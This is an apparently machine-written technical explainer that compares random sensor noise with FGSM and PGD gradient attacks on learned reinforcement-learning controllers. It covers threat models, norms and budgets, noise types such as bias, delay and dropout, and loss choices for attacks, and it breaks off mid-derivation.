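# Sensor Noise, FGSM and PGD as Attacks on Learned Controllers: What Each Models and How Budgets Are Chosen

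## Learned controllers and how their observations are perturbed

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that maps a machine's current sensor readings to an action. Engineers train it either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase the rewards its actions earn, or by having it imitate recorded behaviour. Researchers study such controllers for cars, robots and power grids. The network chooses actions from the readings alone, so a wrong reading can cause a wrong action even when the rest of the machine works correctly.

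Researchers test for this weakness by deliberately adding errors to the readings, commonly with random sensor noise, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD). Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained reinforcement-learning controllers at run time. They used FGSM on four Atari video games, and changes too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image often cut the score by half or more. Papers now plot all three kinds of error together. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), for example, plots success rate against attack size for FGSM, PGD and Gaussian sensor noise. The three rest on different assumptions about where the error comes from, which a shared plot obscures.

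### One control cycle

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard practice task, a network controls a small simulated spacecraft. At each time step it receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt angle, the rate of turn, and two contact switches that read 1 when a leg touches the ground. It then picks one of four actions: fire the left engine, fire the right engine, fire the main engine, or do nothing. The simulator moves the lander and gives a reward, which rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each time step of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, and each time step of side thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100.

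An episode is one attempt, from the top of the screen until the lander crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, the usual measure of a controller's performance. In Gymnasium, a return of 200 points counts as a solution. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) trained one controller to 273.4 points over its best 200 episodes in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark of attacks and defences that includes this lander.

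Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write out the whole cycle under attack. With $s_t$ for the true physical state at step $t$, $h$ for the sensors, $\pi$ for the controller and $P$ for the physics, it runs:

$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad \tilde o_t = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(\tilde o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

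The sensors turn the state $s_t$ into an observation $o_t$, the perturbation $\delta_t$ shifts that observation, and the network picks an action from the shifted version. The machine then moves from its true state $s_t$, which $\delta_t$ does not change. Suppose the lander leans 0.03 radians to the left, and a perturbation of 0.05 turns the reading into a lean of 0.02 to the right. The network may well fire the engine that suits a right lean. If it does, the thrust tips the craft further left.

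A defence that filters the controller's inputs comes after the perturbation. Mohan and colleagues fix the order as observation, attack, defence, network, action, so the filter receives only the corrupted observation.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The standard model of a control task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching each next state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a state-adversarial MDP by adding, for each true state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of states that an adversary may show the controller instead. The adversary picks one of them, the controller acts on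 it, and the environment moves on from the true state $s$. Without such a limit, the adversary could show the controller anything and the problem would be trivial. Zhang and colleagues think of $B(s)$ as the neighbours of $s$, for instance all readings within a sensor's stated error.

For a fixed controller, the worst value that any adversary can force from state $s$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

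Only the controller $\pi$ receives the false state $\hat s$. The physics $p$ and the reward $R$ use the true state $s$. Any loss therefore comes from the controller choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They also point out that an attacker facing a frozen controller has an ordinary MDP to solve, in which the "actions" are false readings and the reward is the controller's reward with the sign flipped. Reinforcement learning can thus train the attacker too. FGSM and PGD need much less computation and, in their usual form, work on a single time step.

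In a three-state example of this model from Zhang and colleagues, the best controller for the undisturbed task earns no reward under attack, because the adversary can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. A controller that acts at random does better there because it ignores its observations. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no memoryless controller that is best from every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows that remembering past observations does not remove this problem. In finite problems, however, a best controller with memory does exist for a given distribution of starting states, and the paper gives an algorithm that approximates it. Calling a controller "the most robust" therefore requires specifying that distribution.

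Sensor noise fits an older model, the partially observable MDP, in which each true state produces observations with fixed probabilities. These probabilities don't depend on the controller, but an adversary's perturbations do, so Zhang and colleagues needed a new model.

Observation attacks also differ from changes to the machine or its environment. A heavier lander or a stronger wind changes $p$, a case researchers study under the name of robust MDPs. Other work perturbs the action after the controller chooses it. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car whose network chooses one steering angle while the wheels receive a slightly different one. It also explains that a change to the dynamics at a single step affects everything that comes after it, while a change to an observation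 affects the future only if it changes the decision at that step. The lander has four discrete actions, so a perturbation that doesn't change which one the controller chooses has no effect on its flight.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

A norm expresses the size of a perturbation, which is a vector of changes, as a single number. Suppose a machine has three readings and the perturbation is $\delta = (0.02, -0.03, 0.06)$. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one reading, 0.06. Its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036} = 0.07$. If all three readings moved by 0.06, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 0.06, but the ℓ2 norm would rise to about 0.104. Moving all $d$ readings by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Huang and colleagues used the factor $\sqrt d$ to make their ℓ2 attacks comparable with their ℓ∞ attacks.

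The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that an attack may apply at one time step, in a stated norm and stated units. In most of the work discussed here the norm is ℓ∞, so $B(s)$ is a box that extends ε to either side of each reading. The units matter because the readings measure different things. Mohan and colleagues test the lander at budgets up to 0.05. In the simulator's own units, 0.05 is about 3 degrees of tilt, or a twentieth of the distance from the pad to the edge of the screen. Changing a leg switch's reading by 0.05 gives a value that the switch never produces.

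A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, how often, with what knowledge and to what end. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and papers on controllers follow much the same scheme. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker aims to minimise the controller's expected total reward, can alter the controller's observations within an ℓ2 budget, and has either full or limited knowledge of the network. Most attacks alter observations at every step, but some do so only at selected steps.

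The attacker's knowledge of the controller usually affects the method most. A white-box attack uses the controller's weights to compute gradients, which measure how much a change in each reading would shift the output. NIST acknowledges that this assumes a very well-informed attacker, but justifies it as a test of the worst case. A transfer attack does not need the target's weights, because it computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target. Huang and colleagues tested substitutes trained with the same algorithm as the target and with a different one. The attack did less harm when the substitute had less in common with the target, but it still did a good deal of harm in most games.

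Fan and colleagues built a substitute for the target network from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching simulator. They never queried the target while preparing the attack. They tested the attack on five tasks at three budgets each, and in 12 of the 15 cases it caused more safety violations than every rival with the same access. Keeping the weights secret therefore appears to offer little protection if recordings of the controller are available.

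### Noise, FGSM and PGD compared

Sensor noise is a random perturbation drawn independently of the controller. Its size is usually given by σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each reading. Sensor noise models an imperfect instrument, although some papers, such as *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use uniform noise between −ε and ε as a baseline for comparison with attacks.

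FGSM computes the gradient of a chosen loss with respect to the observation, then moves every reading by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

PGD takes several smaller gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. Schott and colleagues estimate that it needs tens to hundreds of passes.

| Family | Knowledge of the controller used | Direction | Size at one step | Dependence over time |
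|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | None | Random | Set by σ; a Gaussian draw has no upper limit, a uniform one stops at ε | Usually a fresh, independent draw at each step |
| FGSM | Gradient at the current observation | Sign of the gradient, reading by reading | ε in every reading with a non-zero gradient (ℓ∞ form) | None by design; similar observations can give similar perturbations |
| PGD | Gradients at a series of nearby points | Found by repeated steps | At most ε in any reading (ℓ∞ form) | As for FGSM, apart from an optional random start |

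The last column matters because a gradient attack can push the same reading the same way for many steps in a row, much as a miscalibrated instrument would, whereas independent noise tends to average out. With a frozen network and a fixed attack procedure, the same observation always gets the same perturbation, and a lander's observations change only a little from one step to the next. Neither attack's definition guarantees a steady push, and the direction can also flip between steps. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) studies attackers that are limited in both the size of each perturbation and how much it can differ from the previous one.

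### What differs from attacking an image classifier

FGSM and PGD come from image classification, where the attacker tries to make a network misclassify an image with a known correct label. A controller's observation has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained network already performs well and used its preferred action in place of the label. The attack pushes the network away from that action, so its effectiveness depends on the assumption. Mohan and colleagues had one lander controller, trained with the algorithm PPO, that reached only 122.5 points. On average over their budgets, it scored higher under FGSM and PGD than with clean readings. They do not count this as robustness. Pushing a poor controller away from its preferred action may improve its performance.

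A controller's errors also affect its later observations, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next one. A wrong burn changes where the lander is and therefore every later reading, including unperturbed ones. The lander can end up at tilts and speeds that were rare in training, where the network may respond badly even to accurate data.

The harm, finally, is a property of the whole episode. A frame of needless main-engine thrust costs the lander 0.3 points directly, while the gap between landing and crashing is 200, as much as some 670 such frames. An attack can change many actions and cost little, or change a few near the ground and cost everything. Zhang and colleagues do prove a link between changed actions and lost value. The loss is at most

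$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

times the largest shift that an allowed perturbation can cause in the controller's action probabilities (measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). The bound is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99, α comes to about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no loss can exceed 200 times the largest reward in any case, so the theorem says something only when the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. For a controller that always takes its top-scoring action, the shift is either 0 or 1, and the bound is informative only if no allowed perturbation changes any action.

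Fan and colleagues measure harm as the total safety cost over an episode. They note that an attack that ends the episode early can lower this total while doing more damage, so they also report violations per step and the rate of early endings.

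## Sensor noise as a model of random error

A sensor-noise test measures how well a controller copes with errors that have nothing to do with it. The tester chooses a probability distribution $D$, draws a perturbation $\delta_t$ from it at every time step, and adds it to the observation, regardless of how much harm the error would do at that moment. The controller's score is its average return over many episodes,

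$$J(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta_t \sim D}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This is a reasonable model of, say, the electronic noise in a gyroscope, which is much the same whether the lander is high above the pad or about to touch down.

### Four common kinds of noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent normal draw to each reading:

$$\tilde o_i = o_i + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal N(0,1)$$

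Gaussian noise suits errors that are the sum of many small effects, such as thermal noise in a circuit. Its standard deviation σ can depend on the reading. *RPL* (2026) trains humanoid robots to cross difficult terrain using depth cameras and sets σ to 10% of the measured distance, which is 10 cm at one metre and 30 cm at three.

Uniform noise adds a random value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-a$ and $a$. Its standard deviation is $a/\sqrt3$, or about $0.58a$. Rounding produces roughly this kind of error. An encoder that divides a full turn into 1,000 positions measures joint angles in steps of 0.0063 radians, so its rounding error is at most about 0.003 radians in either direction.

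Salt-and-pepper noise replaces readings. With probability $p$, a reading jumps to one end of its valid range:

$$\tilde o_i = \begin{cases} o_i & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ o_{\min} & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ o_{\max} & \text{with probability } p/2 \end{cases}$$

Replacement noise sets each entry of an observation to a random value with probability $p$. It models dead pixels, transmission errors and false detections. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* includes it among its noise tests. Each robot there receives a small map of 75 zeros and ones, and a false 1 can represent a wall that does not exist. At $p = 0.1$, fewer than four of the 75 entries change on average, because half of the replacements pick the value the entry already had. An entry that changes moves by the full range, so $p$ is a rate of replacement and has no equivalent in ε.

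Channel dropout sets everything from one source to zero with probability $p$:

$$\tilde o_c = m_c\, o_c, \qquad m_c = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The channel $c$ might be one roadside detector or one layer of a map, and the fault might be a broken sensor or a lost connection. The test's difficulty depends heavily on how long an outage lasts. A broken detector gives no data until someone repairs it, but if the tester redraws $m_c$ at every step with $p = 0.25$, the chance that a given channel gives no data for the next ten steps is about one in a million.

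The effect of a missing reading also depends on what replaces it. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tests camera-driven robot controllers on such faults. Blank frames at two of every seven readings cut an undefended controller's success on one task from 100% to 51%. A single stale frame, or a camera that froze for the whole burst, lowered success by at most 8 percentage points. A blank image is probably unlike anything in the training data, whereas an old image is only slightly wrong.

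### Bias, drift and delay

Most noise tests use white noise, drawing an independent error with a mean of zero at each step. Real sensing systems also have errors that persist. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists rounding, drifting bias, correlated ("coloured") noise, latency, irregular timestamps and occasional dropouts.

The difference shows up as soon as anything averages the readings. Suppose a sensor measures a constant angle $x$ with a fixed bias $b$ and white noise $w_i$ of standard deviation σ. The average of $n$ readings is

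$$\bar y = x + b + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i$$

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the $w_i$ has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the mean of the $w_i$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Averaging does not change the bias $b$.

For example, a sensor might have white noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01 radians and a constant bias $b$ = 0.01 radians. Averaging 25 readings reduces the white noise to 0.002 radians, so a smoothing filter appears to remove 80% of the error in a test with white noise alone. With the bias included, the root-mean-square error falls only from 0.014 to 0.010 radians. Averaging 25 readings reduces correlated noise by only about 30% if each error retains 90% of the previous one.

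Sensor noise can average out without a separate filter. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), where a skid-steer loader learns to balance on its two front wheels, the balancing controller receives 30 past readings of each sensor and can learn to combine them. Even if the controller has no memory, the machine's inertia smooths out brief wrong actions in opposite directions. Both effects help against white noise but do little against a constant offset.

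In a gyroscope, a constant bias can cause a much larger error than white noise of the same size. *NeuRIO* (2026), a method for estimating where robots are relative to each other, simulates gyroscope noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians per second. It also adds a bias, drawn when the sensor turns on, with a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.015 radians per second. If a program adds up 100 such readings a second for ten seconds to find how far a machine has tilted, white noise of 0.01 radians per second produces a typical error of 0.2 degrees, while a constant bias of the same size produces an error of nearly 6 degrees. *NeuRIO*'s simulation also lets the bias drift through small random steps, but after a minute the drift's standard deviation is at most about 0.0004 radians per second, so the turn-on bias matters more.

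Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, compared random noise with a constant offset on a learned controller. A robot hand had to fit the cap onto a marker pen it was already holding, using camera estimates of where the parts were. Training included Gaussian position noise with a σ of 1 cm along each axis. The controller earned a reward of 1,280 in its standard evaluation, 964 when σ was raised to 3 cm, and 671 when a constant offset of 3 cm was added to the baseline noise. The baseline noise makes the comparison slightly unequal, but it is too small to explain much of the difference between the last two rewards. In a syringe task, larger offsets made the controller perform worse than a version that had no camera information. Pei and colleagues consider such offsets plausible in practice, since an error in the camera's calibration would cause one.

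Errors can also be shared between sensors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) mentions a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor at once. Independent noise on each reading almost never produces that pattern. The benchmark also calls a constant offset "Drift", so readers should check how a paper defines its noise categories.

Delay is a different kind of error because its size depends on how the machine is moving. If readings arrive $k$ steps late, the controller receives $o_{t-k}$ instead of $o_t$. A delay of 20 milliseconds causes an error of 0.06 radians in a joint turning at 3 radians per second and no error in a joint at rest, so no single σ describes the error from delay. *NavRL++* (2026), a training method for robot navigation, therefore simulates latency separately from Gaussian noise.

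*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that low-pass filters, which smooth out fast changes, add lag and do not correct irregular timing. Averaging the last nine readings at 50 readings a second reduces white noise by a factor of three, but the result lags by four steps, or 80 milliseconds. For a joint turning at 1 radian per second, that lag causes an error of 0.08 radians, which is far more than the filter removes if the original noise had a σ of 0.01 radians. A test of such a filter therefore has to run on a moving machine, with the controller acting on the filtered readings.

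### Comparing σ with ε

Gaussian noise with σ = ε often exceeds a budget of ε, because a normal distribution is unbounded and about 32% of draws are more than one standard deviation from zero. With eight independent readings, the chance that all of them stay within σ is $0.683^8$, or about 5%, so about 95% of observations contain at least one error larger than σ. Over an episode of 300 steps, the largest error is typically around 3.6σ.

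To keep 99% of eight-reading observations inside the ε box, a tester needs a σ of about ε/3.2, which makes the noise much weaker in other respects. The table compares perturbations of eight readings, assuming the FGSM gradient is non-zero for every reading.

| Perturbation | Largest change to any reading (median) | ℓ2 length (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with budget ε | 1.00ε | 2.83ε |
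| Uniform noise between −ε and ε | 0.92ε | 1.63ε |
| Gaussian noise, σ = ε | 1.73ε | 2.83ε |
| Gaussian noise, σ = ε/3.2 | 0.54ε | 0.88ε |

Setting σ = ε matches the ℓ2 length of an FGSM perturbation but usually breaks the ℓ∞ limit. Setting σ = ε/3.2 nearly always respects the limit, but the perturbation is less than a third as long. Either choice is acceptable, but a plot with σ and ε on the same axis needs a note identifying which one was used.

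Clipping changes the noise again. Many tests force each perturbed reading back into its valid range, for instance 0 to 1:

$$\tilde o_i = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, o_i + \delta_i)\bigr)$$

Clipping noisy readings to their valid range prevents impossible inputs, such as a pixel darker than black, but it makes the error one-sided for any reading already at a limit. In the path-finding maps, every entry is 0 or 1, so noise can only raise an empty cell's value and lower an occupied cell's. For an empty cell, clipping sets the negative Gaussian draws to zero, which leaves an error with a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.2, empty cells average 0.08 and occupied cells 0.92. Averaging repeated readings does not remove this bias.

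Clipping is realistic when its limits match the instrument's, because real instruments saturate at the ends of their measuring range. It has almost no effect on readings that stay far from those limits.

### How researchers set noise levels

Manufacturers' data sheets are one source of noise levels. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* trained the controllers for a second machine, a 100 kg electric vehicle, with simulated sensors that matched the resolution, saturation and noise level of the real ones. The noise was Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.01 m/s² for acceleration, 0.02 rad/s for rotation and 0.1 rad/s for wheel speed. The simulated pitch angle had no noise, although the real one was an estimate from a filter inside the sensor unit. A data sheet describes the sensor alone and doesn't account for the vibration of the machine that carries it.

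Logged residuals are closer to actual operation. To get them, an engineer records the sensor's output alongside a more accurate reference and subtracts the reference from the output. The mean of the residuals estimates the bias, their standard deviation estimates σ, and the correlation between successive residuals shows how far the noise is from white.

Pei and colleagues made a related measurement by keeping each object still, hiding part of it, and comparing the camera system's position estimates with a reference taken when the object was fully visible. Most valid estimates were within 1.5 cm of the reference, in line with the 1 cm σ used in training, but severe obstruction produced large errors or made the system lose the object. The researchers counted lost objects and errors above 2 cm as failures and reported them separately, so a Gaussian fitted to the valid estimates would leave out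 those failures.

A third source is the range of noise that researchers add in simulation when they train robots to walk. These ranges are easy to find in papers and come in physical units, so they are tempting to reuse in a test. Four papers from 2026 show how much they vary. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* trains a humanoid to keep its balance and get up after falls. *Mind Your Steps* trains a humanoid to place its feet accurately. *CrossBFM* trains humanoids to copy recorded movements, and *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* covers legged robots that use a map of the terrain.

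| Paper | Joint position (rad) | Joint velocity (rad/s) | Body rotation (rad/s) | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* | ±0.1 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | Uniform |
| *Mind Your Steps* | ±0.03 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 | Normal |
| *CrossBFM* | ±0.01 | ±0.1 (no unit given) | ±0.1 (no unit given) | Uniform |
| *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* | ±0.01 | ±1.5 | ±0.2 | Uniform |

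The joint-position noise ranges differ by a factor of ten. Joint encoders on modern robots are unlikely to differ that much, so the ranges probably depend more on how hard each team wanted training to be than on the sensors.

Some entries are also ambiguous. *Mind Your Steps* gives a normal distribution as a ± range, so ±0.03 could be one standard deviation, in which case about a third of the errors are larger than 0.03, or a three-sigma limit, in which case the standard deviation is 0.01. *CrossBFM* multiplies joint velocities by 0.05 before they reach the network, so noise of ±0.1 means 0.1 radians per second if it is added before that scaling and 2 radians per second if it is added after.

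Two of these papers treat persistent errors separately. *CrossBFM* adds a fixed encoder bias of up to 0.01 radians and an actuator delay of up to 20 milliseconds, and the terrain-map paper adds an offset of up to 3 cm to the map. *CrossBFM* also switches its randomisation off for evaluation, so its published scores are for undisturbed simulation. Even with the noise on, testing at the training level would only show that the controller handles the kind of errors it was trained on. The 3 cm tests on the robot hand are more informative because their errors are larger than the training noise and of a different kind.

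### Sensor loss in traffic-signal control

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested traffic-light controllers under Gaussian noise and under sensor loss, as separate attacks. Each simulated intersection had four sensors, one per direction. In the severe version of sensor loss, the readings from the west and east sensors became zero. The paper's defence, also called MDRC, reconstructs the traffic readings before the controller receives them, and the study compared it with an earlier defence called RobustLight. The table gives average travel times in seconds on one road network based on the city of Jinan, where lower times are better.

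| Controller and defence | Gaussian noise, scale 4.0 | Two of four sensors lost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no defence | 329 | 699 |
| Learned controller with RobustLight | 346 | 539 |
| Learned controller with MDRC | 282 | 649 |
| Hand-designed rule, no defence | 290 | 1,060 |

Without a defence, the hand-designed rule beats the learned controller under Gaussian noise but does far worse when sensors fail. The two defences also switch order on this network. MDRC does better than RobustLight under Gaussian noise, where RobustLight makes the learned controller slightly worse, but RobustLight helps more under sensor loss. On the other four networks that Li and colleagues tested with this controller, MDRC did better than RobustLight with two sensors lost. Still, on this network, someone who ran only the Gaussian test would have picked the wrong defence for a sensor failure.

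A fixed timetable, which uses no sensors, gave 428 seconds on the same network, better than every result in the table's last column. This is probably because a lost sensor reads zero, which looks like an empty road. The error is always in the same direction, so it doesn't average out, and the controller may keep giving too little green time to queues it has no data on.

The study also shows why a noise level needs a full definition. Its Gaussian noise is a draw from $\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ multiplied by the scale, but the paper does not give μ or σ. At a scale of 4.0, uniform noise raised the undefended learned controller's travel time to 497 seconds, compared with 329 seconds for Gaussian noise. If μ were 0 and σ were 1, the Gaussian noise would have the larger standard deviation, 4.0 against 2.3, and would be expected to do more harm. The true σ may have been well below 1, in which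 case the two results come from noise of quite different strength.

### Rare and chosen errors

A controller that passes a noise test has shown good average performance under the noise distribution, level and timing that the tester assumed. A good average can still include rare, severe failures. For example, a lander that scores 270 points in each of 99 episodes and crashes with −100 in the hundredth averages 266.

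The number of episodes limits how tightly a test can bound the rate of such events. If $n$ independent episodes pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* evaluates each controller in 300 simulated episodes, so even a controller that never failed could have a true failure rate of about 1%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* runs 30 episodes at each noise setting, which raises the bound to nearly 10%.

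An attacker with the controller's gradients can compute, at every step, whether to raise or lower each of eight sensor readings. Independent noise has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight directions at a given step. The chance of matching them for ten steps in a row is about 1 in 10²⁴, so no practical number of noisy episodes will include such a sequence.

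## FGSM and PGD: one gradient step and many

At each control step, FGSM follows the gradient of a loss once, and PGD follows it repeatedly. Both methods build on a simple result about linear functions.

### The linear case

Suppose a controller chooses between two actions, A and B, by computing a weighted sum of its readings, $m = w \cdot x$. It picks A if this margin is positive and B if it is negative. An attacker who wants to turn A into B may add a perturbation $\delta$ that changes each reading by at most ε. The margin then changes by

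$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

Each term involves only one reading, so the attacker can treat the readings separately. The lowest possible value of $w_i\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker gets by setting $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Adding up the terms gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

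where $\|w\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker who wants to raise the margin uses $+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ and gains the same amount.

For example, take $w = (2, -1, 1.5, -3)$ and $x = (0.10, -0.05, 0.20, 0)$. The margin is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.55, so the controller picks A. The absolute weights add up to 7.5, so a budget of ε can lower the margin by up to 7.5ε. The action flips once ε exceeds 0.55/7.5 = 0.073. With ε = 0.08, the perturbation is (−0.08, 0.08, −0.08, 0.08), the readings become (0.02, 0.03, 0.12, 0.08) and the margin falls to −0.05. The fourth reading contributed nothing to the original margin, but it accounts for 0.24 of the 0.60 drop because it has the largest absolute weight.

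The best perturbation depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves the readings in proportion to their weights, which changes the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2 = 4.03\varepsilon$ and flips the action at ε = 0.136. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, the attacker puts the whole change into the reading with the largest weight. This changes the margin by 3ε and flips the action at ε = 0.183.

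### FGSM on a neural network

A neural network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it well over a small enough region. The attacker chooses a loss $L$, a number that rises as the controller's output moves in the direction the attacker wants, and approximates it near the true observation $o$:

$$L(o + \delta) \approx L(o) + \nabla_o L(o) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_o L(o)$ lists how fast the loss rises with each reading, so it plays the same role as $w$ in the linear case. The best perturbation for the approximation is therefore

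$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_o L(o)\bigr)$$

which is FGSM. The attacker gets the gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the derivative is with respect to the readings.

Huang and colleagues explain that this crude approximation often works because deep networks often learn functions made of linear pieces, which can be surprisingly large. If the budget box lies inside one piece, FGSM finds the best perturbation for a choice between two actions. If the box spans several pieces, the gradient at $o$ may not describe the function on the far side.

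FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves a reading that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it a lot. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this doesn't reduce how far the other readings can move, because the budget limits each reading separately. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues used the gradient itself instead of its sign, with $\delta = \varepsilon\nabla L$. They argued that pixels are all the same kind of quantity, while a robot's state mixes quantities such as angles and speeds, so a fixed step can be far too large for one reading and too small for another.

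Without the sign, ε no longer limits how much each reading can change. In the four-number example, ε = 0.08 would move the fourth reading by 0.24. The attack also becomes more sensitive to the choice of units. Converting an angle from radians to degrees multiplies the reading by 57.3 and divides its gradient by 57.3. For the same ε, the change in the physical angle is then 57.3 times smaller with FGSM and about 3,300 times smaller with the raw gradient. Putting the readings on a common scale before the attack deals with mixed units more directly. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) does this on classic control tasks, using the normalisation that came with its trained controllers.

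### Choosing a loss without a correct label

For a controller with discrete actions, the usual loss treats the controller's own preferred action as the correct answer. With $a^*$ for the action that has the highest probability on the true observation, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(\tilde o) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid \tilde o)$$

The loss rises as the controller becomes less likely to pick $a^*$. In the two-action example, let the probability of A be $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so that the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,w$. At a margin of 0.55, $p$ is 0.63 and the gradient is about (−0.73, 0.37, −0.55, 1.10). Each component has the opposite sign to that of $w$, so FGSM produces the same perturbation as in the linear case.

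Some controllers have no action probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the total discounted reward that the controller can expect after taking it, and picks the action with the highest one. A tiny change in the observation almost never changes which action is highest, so the gradient of the choice itself is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues got around this by converting the Q-values to probabilities with the softmax function:

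$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(o,b)}}$$

The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the gradient, and the controller still takes its top action.

If the top Q-value exceeds all the others by more than about 104, the softmax probabilities of the other actions round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then zero too, and FGSM does nothing. Gaps between actions at a single step are usually much smaller, but a controller trained on large rewards could produce gaps this large. The gradient of the difference between the runner-up's Q-value and the preferred action's does not vanish in this way. Zhang and colleagues use such a difference when they train DQNs to resist attacks.

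Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposes a loss that takes account of every action:

$$L(\tilde o) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

The loss is largest when the perturbed controller puts its probability on the action it considered least likely before the attack. Huang and colleagues' loss increases with any move away from the preferred action, even to one that is nearly as good. The pseudocode in Wang's paper leaves out the minus sign, so copying it literally produces an attack that pushes the controller towards its preferred action.

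With continuous actions, such as motor torques, there is usually no single action probability to push down. Attackers instead maximise the change in the action, for instance its squared length:

$$L(\tilde o) = \|\pi(\tilde o) - \pi(o)\|_2^2$$

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, use this loss against controllers for a surgical robot. If the controller outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and perturbed distributions gives a weighted version:

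$$L(\tilde o) = \tfrac12\,\bigl(\mu(\tilde o)-\mu(o)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\tilde o)-\mu(o)\bigr)$$

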